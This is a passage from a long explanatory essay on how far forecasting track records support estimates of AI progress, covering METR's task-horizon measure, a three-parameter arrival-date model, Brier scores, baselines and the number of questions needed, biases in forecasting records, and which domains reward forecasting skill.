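# When forecasters beat chance, and which estimates about AI progress their record supports

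## The claim, and the terms it uses

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will reach some ability, such as doing all the programming at the company that builds them, and how fast they will improve until then. Forecasters cannot get these dates directly from past data, because the events have no close precedent, so they build models. They pick a measurable quantity, assume a rule for its growth, and calculate when it will reach a level they think important. The output depends on the model's *parameters*, the numbers it takes as inputs, such as a growth rate.

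Somebody had to estimate each of those numbers, and the finished chart shows little about how they did it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to estimate when AI will automate first coding and then AI research. The group said that only some of the parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It published the model anyway because an explicit model lets other people see the guesses and change them. The group's best guess was also that extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the period measured, has a better historical record than intuition alone.

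A reader who gets a date from such a model has to decide which of the numbers behind it to believe. One answer is that an estimate deserves trust in proportion to the record of similar estimates. How much trust that gives an estimate depends heavily on what counts as a record and what counts as similar.

### Forecasts and their records

A *probability forecast* is a stated probability for an outcome that people can later check, such as "70% that it rains in Oslo tomorrow". A question *resolves* when people know the answer and can score the forecasts on it. The Oslo question resolves at midnight tomorrow.

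Many predictions can't be clearly scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched old long-range forecasts for lessons that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy could use. One forecaster wrote in 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone with the measurements can check. Another wrote in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Most of the old forecasts also came without a probability, which matters because someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%.

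The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. It was 28 years for the carbon dioxide forecast and is one day for rain in Oslo. A *domain* is a class of questions that are similar in subject, data and causes. Next week's weather is one domain, and elections within a year are another.

A *track record* is a set of resolved and scored forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. The full set of rain probabilities that a weather service issued last year is a track record, but ten picked for their accuracy are not. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting ignored this condition. People who thought such forecasting feasible listed old predictions that looked prescient, and people who thought it hopeless listed failures.

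Some checks fall in between. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development that they had helped write. They found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This compares predictions with outcomes, but it covers only the first year of one scenario, the forecasters graded their own work, and measuring the pace of progress does not score stated probabilities.

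Experts and superforecasters supply most of the estimates, and one person can be both. An *expert* has professional knowledge of a subject, whatever their forecasting record. A professor of machine learning is an expert on AI even if she has never written down a probability. A *superforecaster* is someone whom researchers or organisers selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. An accountant who finished near the top of a tournament on world politics could be one.

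### The task horizon and a model with three parameters

Much recent forecasting of AI progress starts from the *task horizon*, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's task horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, or at another stated rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. For example, METR estimated GPT-5's task horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

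METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% is an average over tasks on which the agent's success rate varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

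The number does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also applies only to a particular kind of work. In a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main developers put task horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

Suppose now that the task horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, and that at some length of task an AI could take over a whole job. Three parameters then fix when that happens:

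arrival date = today + *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

Here *H* is today's task horizon, *T* is the task horizon that the forecaster thinks is enough to automate the job, and *d* is the doubling time, which is how long the task horizon takes to double. Both horizons must use the same success rate. Tasks must become *T* / *H* times longer, which takes log₂(*T* / *H*) doublings, and multiplying that number by *d* gives the wait. If *H* is one hour and *T* is eight hours, the task horizon has to double three times, so the wait is three doubling times. The formula assumes steady growth, with a task horizon of *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after a time *t*. Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*).

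The wait is proportional to *d*, so a doubling time twice as long means a wait twice as long. The wait grows only with the logarithm of *T*, so a threshold twice as high adds one doubling time, and a threshold a thousand times as high adds about ten. Errors in *T* can still matter, because people's guesses about *T* vary far more than their guesses about *d*.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods mainly used these three parameters, with further terms for cost, speed and changes in the trend. It set *H* at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate, and *d* at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about *T*. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's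 was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's figure is about ten doublings from 15 minutes and Lifland's is about sixteen. The two ends of Lifland's interval are almost fourteen doublings apart.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked for another quantity to extrapolate because of the same problem. They wrote that it was unclear which task horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Their favoured substitute is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Like the formula, their simple version uses a value today, a doubling time and a threshold. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and a threshold of 20 for full automation. That leaves only a little over four doublings,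 so an error in the threshold would change the forecast less. But today's value is harder to measure, because it rests partly on employees' reports of their own speed.

### The argument in four premises

The case for letting trust follow the record runs as follows.

1. Confidence does not show that a judgement is reliable; scored forecasts do.
2. Scores hold for the domain and the forecast horizon in which forecasters earned them.
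3. A model's output is no more reliable than the parameters that drive it.
4. Some of those parameters resemble quantities that people have forecast well, and others do not.

So trust in a model of AI progress should follow the record, parameter by parameter.

Premise 1 requires probabilities that forecasters recorded beforehand, which are harder to fake than confidence, and which others can compare with the outcomes and with a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster has to beat. A recent case meets the first requirement. In August 2026 even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and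 colleagues (2026) inferred a factor of 1.7 from this estimate and changed their forecasts. Because they had published a number, everyone could see how surprised they ought to be. But this is only one case, and events with a 4% probability do happen one time in twenty-five. METR's range for the overall speed-up also ran from 1.3 to 3, so the question has hardly resolved. The premise is weakest where no scores exist, because forecasters without a record haven't been shown to fail, and the most important questions about AI may resolve too late for anyone to be scored on them.

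Premise 2 is needed because a good record in one domain may not carry over to another. As Muehlhauser pointed out, people who forecast sports or weather may get better scores than people who forecast new social movements merely because their questions are easier. He also noted that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament research behind much of the superforecasters' reputation, looked one to six months ahead, and concluded that they are little evidence about forecasts over ten years or more. No one has a rule for how similar two domains must be before a record carries over. Eli Lifland and the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni disagreed about this in 2025 when they debated intuitive estimates in AI forecasts.

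The evidence for premise 3 is how much a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the task horizon becomes. According to the note from METR, changing this parameter alone can shift the model's forecast for fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050, and forecasters have little data on it. Precision in the rest of the model cannot make up for this uncertainty.

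The premise sets only an upper limit on how good a model can be, because a model with sound parameters can still have the wrong rule. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the formula treats these tenfold steps as equal. A model can also exceed the limit if errors in different parameters cancel. In August, Lifland and colleagues took some encouragement from finding that task horizons, coding uplift and company revenue led to similar dates. All three fed the same larger model, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be.

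The three parameters differ on premise 4. *H* is more a measurement than a forecast, though a rough one. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite gave unreliable values above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

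Forecasters can compare their estimates of the doubling time with past data. METR originally estimated it at about seven months for the period since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave three reasons why two of them had shortened their estimates of *d* from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5: METR had a new task suite with a faster trend, newly tested models had kept to that trend, and they had re-examined the older data points. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of *T* from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may have been right, but forecasters can test an estimate of *d* against new models every few months, whereas nobody can observe *T* until an AI has taken over the job.

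Even *d* only partly resembles the quantities that have been forecast well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure describes benchmark tasks and overstates what AI achieves in real research. He reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that the task horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, a good record of forecasting the benchmark trend comes from a different domain than the one that matters for automating a job. Deciding which similarities count is a judgement with no track record of its own.

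On this argument, a reader should assess each estimate in a model of AI progress separately rather than accept or reject the whole model. In the three-parameter model, the reader could take *H* from recent measurements within METR's reliable range, rely on *d* for about as far ahead as forecasters have successfully predicted similar trends, and treat *T* as an open question with a wide range of answers. Lifland and Jurkovic would probably object to stopping there. They think forecasting highly advanced AI requires intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The claim is compatible with using such judgement, but a guess at *T* does not become more credible because it appears in a formula with two better-supported numbers.

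## What it takes to beat chance

A track record supports an estimate only if its forecasts were better than those someone who didn't know the subject could have made. Checking this requires a score, a baseline, and enough questions to rule out luck. Each is easy to get wrong, and a forecaster who knows very little can still beat "chance" by a wide margin.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual score for yes-or-no questions comes from weather forecasting. To calculate it, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that number and the forecast probability, square the gap, and average the squares over all the questions:

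Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is the outcome and *n* is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores are twice as large as modern ones.

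Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that forecasters might study the scoring system instead of the weather. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the reason to do that. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and writes down *f*. Her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.3 × *f*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)². This is lowest when *f* is 0.7, so she does best by writing down what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

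Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting website Metaculus describes a rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of that probability, which is proper and penalizes confident wrong forecasts far more than the Brier score does.

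### Calibration and discrimination

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, 10 resolve yes. A forecaster gives a 30% probability of yes to 20 of them, and 6 of those resolve yes. She gives 5% to the other 80, and 4 of those resolve yes. Her Brier score is 0.08.

Her *calibration*, the agreement between her probabilities and how often the events happen, is perfect. Events she gave a 30% chance happened 6 times in 20, and events she gave a 5% chance happened 4 times in 80. Real forecasters rarely manage this. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more.

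*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that resolved yes than to one that resolved no, counting ties as half. The name is short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of events a forecaster catches against the share of false alarms as the threshold for a warning moves. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The forecaster above ranked 51% of yes-no pairs correctly and tied on 43%, which gives an AUC of 0.72.

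Muehlhauser explains the AUC, roughly, as how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%, but the two can differ widely. The forecaster in our example never went above 50%, so she was on the right side for 90 of the 100 questions. Someone who said 10% every time would also be on the right side for 90, but would have an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC also ignores calibration. If the forecaster had halved all her probabilities, her AUC would be the same, although her numbers would then be too low to act on. The Brier score depends on both qualities, and it splits into three parts:

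Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and it measures how hard the questions are for someone who cannot tell them apart. Separation measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's groups lie from the overall base rate, here 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.1)² = 0.01. With no calibration error, her total score is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The score is low mostly because the questions have low uncertainty, since her ability to tell them apart lowered it by only 0.01.

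### Four baselines

The *skill score* turns this into a comparison. It is the share of a baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. Four baselines are common.

| Baseline | Forecast it makes | When it is easy to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | The same probability for every answer | When most questions have the same answer |
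| Base rate | The frequency of such events in the past | When some cases are visibly likelier than others |
| No change | The latest value again | When the quantity grows steadily |
| Continued trend | The latest value plus recent growth | When growth visibly speeds up or slows down |

Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so our forecaster, who scores 0.08, removes 1 − 0.08/0.25 = 68% of the error of equal odds. Always saying 10% scores (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01)/100 = 0.09, and she removes only 1 − 0.08/0.09 = 11% of that error. Someone who knew only that such events are rare, and said 10% every time, would have removed 64% of the error of equal odds, so beating chance may show no more knowledge than that. Metaculus, which compares forecasts with equal odds in its Baseline score, describes that baseline as "pretty easy to beat".

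The base rate in this example is a little unfair to the forecaster, because nobody knew beforehand that exactly 10 events would happen. Brier made the same point about rain. A fair baseline uses only what people could have known at the time. If the rate in past data had been 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.10 and the forecaster's skill would have been 20%.

Meteorologists learned to be careful about baselines in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" 2,803 times and got 96.6% right. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have got 98.2% right. Finley's forecasts were still informative, since tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings and only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado. If he had given probabilities of 28% and 1%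 instead of yes and no, his error would have been about 14% lower than if he had forecast the base rate every time. Because his yes-or-no forecasts couldn't express doubt, their error was nearly twice that of the base rate.

The choice between the last two baselines, no change and a continued trend, matters most for quantities that grow. Suppose something has doubled every year, stands at 100 today and reaches 190 next year. A forecaster who predicted 170 has a squared error of 400. The no-change forecast of 100 has a squared error of 8,100, so the forecaster's skill against it is 95%. The continued trend predicts 200 and has a squared error of 100, so the forecaster's skill against it is −300%. Measures of AI progress such as the task horizon have grown fast for years, and a forecaster only has to know this to beat the no-change baseline. A record therefore supports a forecaster's judgement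 about a doubling time only if it beats the continued trend. A record that only matches the trend supports simple extrapolation.

Even a base rate can be too easy to beat if it averages over different kinds of questions. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warned that weather services do this when they combine places with different climates. Suppose there are 50 questions about a coast where it rains on 90% of days and 50 about a desert where it rains on 10%. Always forecasting the combined base rate of 50% scores 0.25. Someone who cannot tell which days will be rainy in either place can still score 0.09 by always saying 90% for the coast and 10% for the desert. That gives them a skill of 64% and an AUC of 0.90.

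Whether a forecaster beats chance depends on the average size of their lead over equal odds, not on the share of questions on which they did better. Peter Muehlbacher has pointed out a problem with using the share. A perfect forecast for the sum of two dice gives more than equal odds to the totals from 5 to 9 and less to the others, so it beats equal odds on only two rolls in three.

### How many questions it takes

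Our forecaster's lead over the base rate was 0.01. To see whether luck could explain it, we can subtract her squared error on each question from the baseline's. These paired differences average 0.01 but are very uneven. She gained less than 0.01 on each of 76 questions, and 0.32 on each of the six events that happened after she had given them a 30% chance. Had three of those six not happened, she would have finished behind someone who always said 10%.

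The differences in this example have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of about 0.09. Round it to 0.1. The 95% interval for the true lead is the average plus or minus 1.96 × 0.1/√*n*, which for 100 questions runs from −0.01 to 0.03 and so includes zero. To exclude zero, 1.96 × 0.1/√*n* must be smaller than 0.01:

*n* > (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

So it takes about 384 questions to show a lead of 0.01, if the observed average is exactly 0.01. But a forecaster whose true lead is 0.01 will average less than that about half the time, and needs about 785 questions for an 80% chance of passing the test. Larger leads take far fewer questions to show. With the same spread, an observed average of 0.05 would need only 16, compared with 384 for 0.01.

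The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about a single subject seldom are. Suppose a forecaster expects fast AI progress and answers 100 questions about what AI systems will do next year. If progress is fast she does well on nearly all of them, and if it is slow she does badly on nearly all of them. When every pair of paired differences has the same correlation ρ, the questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

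effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 100/10.9, or about 9. At this correlation, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 10, so adding more questions from that year could never bring it to 384.

Spreading the questions over largely unrelated causes does help. If the 100 questions fell into ten unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 only inside each group, they would be about as informative as 53 independent questions. In tournaments, Metaculus gives lower weights to questions that are highly correlated with others. For AI progress, the obvious way to get unrelated groups is to use questions from different years, but this is slow, and even different years share some causes, such as companies' spending on computing.

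### How a record can mislead

A large set of questions can still mislead if the questions are badly chosen. The simplest way to look good is to answer easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. He also notes that anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin. Calibration without discrimination is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

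Vague wording lets a forecaster decide afterwards what the forecast meant. For subjects that are hard to word exactly, Open Philanthropy describes the remedy of naming judges in advance. Metaculus once asked whether a disputed type of nuclear reaction would "prove effective" before 2019. Two named people were to decide whether the evidence was fairly convincing, and a panel of three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. This makes the question answerable, but a forecaster then has to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics.

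People also remember forecasts because they came true. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated what happens when people judge forecasters only on extreme events. They drew 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. The first used all the available information correctly. The second, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large error when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, 1.61 against 2.12.

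Someone who always predicts a crash, or always predicts a breakthrough, will eventually seem prescient, so evaluators need to look at a forecaster's full track record. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the value the forecaster stated and then averaging the outcomes in each group. An evaluator who instead starts from the outcomes and looks back at who foresaw them will penalise well-calibrated people.

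Questions with a deadline can produce the same bias even when everyone's memory is accurate. "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2030. Someone who scores such questions in 2027 will find only yes answers among those that have resolved, so forecasters who expected everything to happen soon will look very accurate. An unbiased record includes only questions whose deadlines have passed.

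Luck becomes a problem when many people forecast and only the winner gets attention. If 1,000 people answer fifty yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best of them will typically get about 36 right, which looks like skill. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and AI systems, has about fifty questions, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* attributes a good part of any single result to luck. Winning again on new questions is better evidence of skill. Two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were also in the top ten in the interim summer results, while an AI system from the company Preseen had dropped to 40th.

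The same article reports a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If every bet had been fair, the chance of such a gain would be at most 35/2,000,000, or about one in 57,000. A large exchange might well have a customer that lucky, but far fewer people run AI forecasting companies, so an actual edge is a more likely explanation than luck if the founder's account is accurate. The gain would show an edge over other bettors on Kalshi, but not an ability to forecast events ten years away.

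Forecasters look worse than they are when a question's threshold is set at the value they already expect. Suppose everyone can predict a country's population in 2030 to within 1%, and a question asks whether it will be above or below the official projection. An honest forecaster has to say about 50%, which gives her a Brier score of 0.25 and no skill against equal odds, because the Projection already includes everything she can predict. Question writers often set thresholds at the expected value on purpose, because such questions are more interesting to answer. Scores near chance on these questions show that forecasters could not improve on the expected value, but not how accurate that value was. For a parameter such as a doubling time, the distance between the predicted and actual values is a more useful record.

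### Why old long-range forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why his search through old long-range forecasts taught him little.

1. The wording was often too imprecise to judge. In 1964 someone forecast a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.
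2. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. A forecast from 1980 held that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The available sources gave figures for other years, and they left open what counts as one city.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
4. Usually there was no baseline, so nobody could tell how hard the forecasts had been. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this in his studies of expert judgement by offering fixed sets of answers, so that a random guess had a known chance of being right, such as one in three.
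5. Forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.
6. Hardly any study could show what had made some forecasts better than others, since few had used random assignment or anything comparable.
7. It was unclear whether the old forecasts resembled the ones that his employer makes when it decides on grants.

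Further study of old forecasts did not solve the problem. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018, but then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. This was partly because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts on other kinds of forecasts.

These obstacles leave the accuracy of long-range forecasting mostly unknown, not proven poor. Forecasters can remove the first five today by writing exact questions, stating probabilities, recording a baseline and promising to keep score. Random assignment would deal with the sixth. But nobody can use the results for ten years, and the seventh obstacle will remain even then, because people will always want to apply a record to questions that differ from those in it.

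### Whether predictability depends on the choice of questions

Some critics take the seventh obstacle further and argue that there is no fact about how predictable the future is, or how good people are at predicting it. There is no natural way to list all the facts about the future and weight them, so any average depends on who wrote the questions. Forecasters look superb at any forecast horizon if enough questions are about near-certainties, such as whether the sun will exist in ten years, and useless if enough are about coin flips.

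Psychologists found in many experiments that people were more confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions than their accuracy justified, especially on hard questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed a theory that predicts when these effects should appear, disappear or reverse. It attributes part of the overconfidence to how experimenters picked the questions. For example, warmer cities tend to lie further south, so people who rely on that rule will usually be right, but they will look overconfident if a researcher picks mainly the exceptions. Selecting questions at random reduces overconfidence, but has not removed it in every experiment.

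A forecasting record can be meaningful even though, as critics say, "the future" has no single degree of predictability. If a fixed rule selects the questions, such as every monthly inflation figure that a statistics office publishes, other people can check the average skill on them. The result applies only to that domain, forecast horizon and baseline. Muehlhauser suspects that nobody can beat chance on which party will hold a majority two elections from now, and he also notes that some of his employer's grants rely on stable long-run trends continuing. These can both be true because they concern different kinds of question, and averaging skill across the two would not help a grant-maker.

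Comparing forecasters on the same questions also removes some of the effect of question difficulty, since easy questions are easy for everyone. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than everyone else who answered. But this only ranks forecasters, and the best of ten can still do worse than the base rate. A user who wants to know how far to trust a forecast also needs to know how the forecaster compares with a baseline.

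People can still choose different comparison sets. To assess a forecast of the task horizon's doubling time, one person might use past forecasts of computer hardware, and another might use past forecasts of economic growth. Both can publish their selection rules before they look at the scores, so that neither can pick a set because it gives the answer they prefer. If the forecasters did better than assuming the trend would continue in both sets, the estimate gains support whichever set is used. If they did better in only one, the disagreement is about which set is more similar to AI progress, and more scores from either set will not settle it.

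## Which domains reward forecasting skill

Deciding which past forecasts resemble a forecast of AI progress requires some explanation of why forecasters succeed in one domain and fail in another. The best-known explanation comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. It is safer to judge an intuition by how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn its regularities.

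### What makes a domain learnable

People can develop forecasting skill only where something they can observe now has a stable relationship with what happens later. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. They couldn't explain how at first, but researchers found the cues by questioning them about particular cases. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The relationship doesn't have to be certain. Poker rewards skill even though good players often lose a hand, because better bets win more over many hands.

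Learning a regularity takes many similar cases and quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander has seen many fires, but perhaps never one in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, and his experience may fail him there. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease he was predicting.

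In financial markets, a forecaster's success also depends on what rivals know. If public information showed that a stock was going to rise, traders would buy it until the price reflected that information. Price patterns that anyone can profit from therefore tend to disappear as people learn them. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because predicting a storm doesn't change its course.

Kahneman and Klein partly refined an older list from Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992). Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different tasks. Decision researchers had mostly studied domains involving human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had studied static domains, such as physics. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among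 stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when their tasks were repetitive and predictable, gave feedback, and concerned things rather than behaviour. Skill could also vary within a profession. Auditors are on both of his lists because they may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly.

Both accounts include predictability, experience and feedback, but they differ on much of the rest. Shanteau treats it as favourable when the objects of judgement stay the same, whereas Kahneman and Klein class firefighting as fairly predictable even though a fire changes by the minute. Shanteau also lists agreement among experts and the use of decision aids, which may result from skill in a field, while Kahneman and Klein concentrate on the conditions needed to develop it.

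Shanteau also identifies experts by their standing in their profession, which is different from a record of accurate predictions. As Kahneman and Klein point out, an experienced clinician can predict better than a novice but still less accurately than a formula that uses the same information.

Formulas often predict better than professionals where regularities are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage comes from their consistency. In one experiment, 29 clinicians classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, and a researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always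 more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A domain can therefore be partly predictable even when people show no skill in it, and a fair test of forecasters has to compare them with a simple rule.

### Domains against their baselines

Daily weather meets the conditions about as well as any domain can. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that human forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and better than those of an operational forecasting model, but only about as good as a linear regression. The differences between tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters. Meteorologists do worse at forecasting hail than routine weather.

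Exchange rates are a classic example of forecasting failure. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) found that the leading economic models predicted the dollar's value one to twelve months ahead no better than the assumption that the rate would not change. They estimated each model on past data, made forecasts, then moved forward in time and repeated the exercise. The models did no better even though Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates and incomes, which a real forecaster would not have.

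Later tests have softened this result without overturning it. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, tried newer models and found none that consistently beat a forecast of no change. Rossi (2013) reviewed the literature in *Exchange Rate Predictability* and found that success depended on the predictor, period, forecast horizon and evaluation method. Some simple models did forecast better than that baseline in some periods, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which model to use and when.

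Economists forecast growth better than they forecast recessions. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) found that economists in a long-running US survey beat simple statistical models of past growth at short forecast horizons. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters were usually aware that a recession year would differ from other years, but they badly underestimated the downturn until the year was almost over.

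Looking only at recession years selects forecasts by their outcomes. Rudebusch and Williams (2009) avoided this in *Forecasting Recessions* by scoring the probabilities that US forecasters gave in good and bad times alike. They found that the forecasters had essentially no ability to predict recessions a few quarters ahead. A simple rule did better using only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which anyone could look up.

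Financial returns leave even less room for skill. *The M6 Forecasting Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long live contest in which 163 teams forecast the returns of 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds. For each four-week period, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth, the next fifth, and so on. Fewer than a quarter of the teams did better than they would have by giving every fifth the same probability, and the best team's error was only about 2% lower than that baseline. Luck could account for some of that, because so many teams competed.

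More training doesn't reliably improve forecasts. Yates, McDaniel and Brown studied stock forecasts by undergraduate and graduate finance students to explain why the undergraduates sometimes did better.

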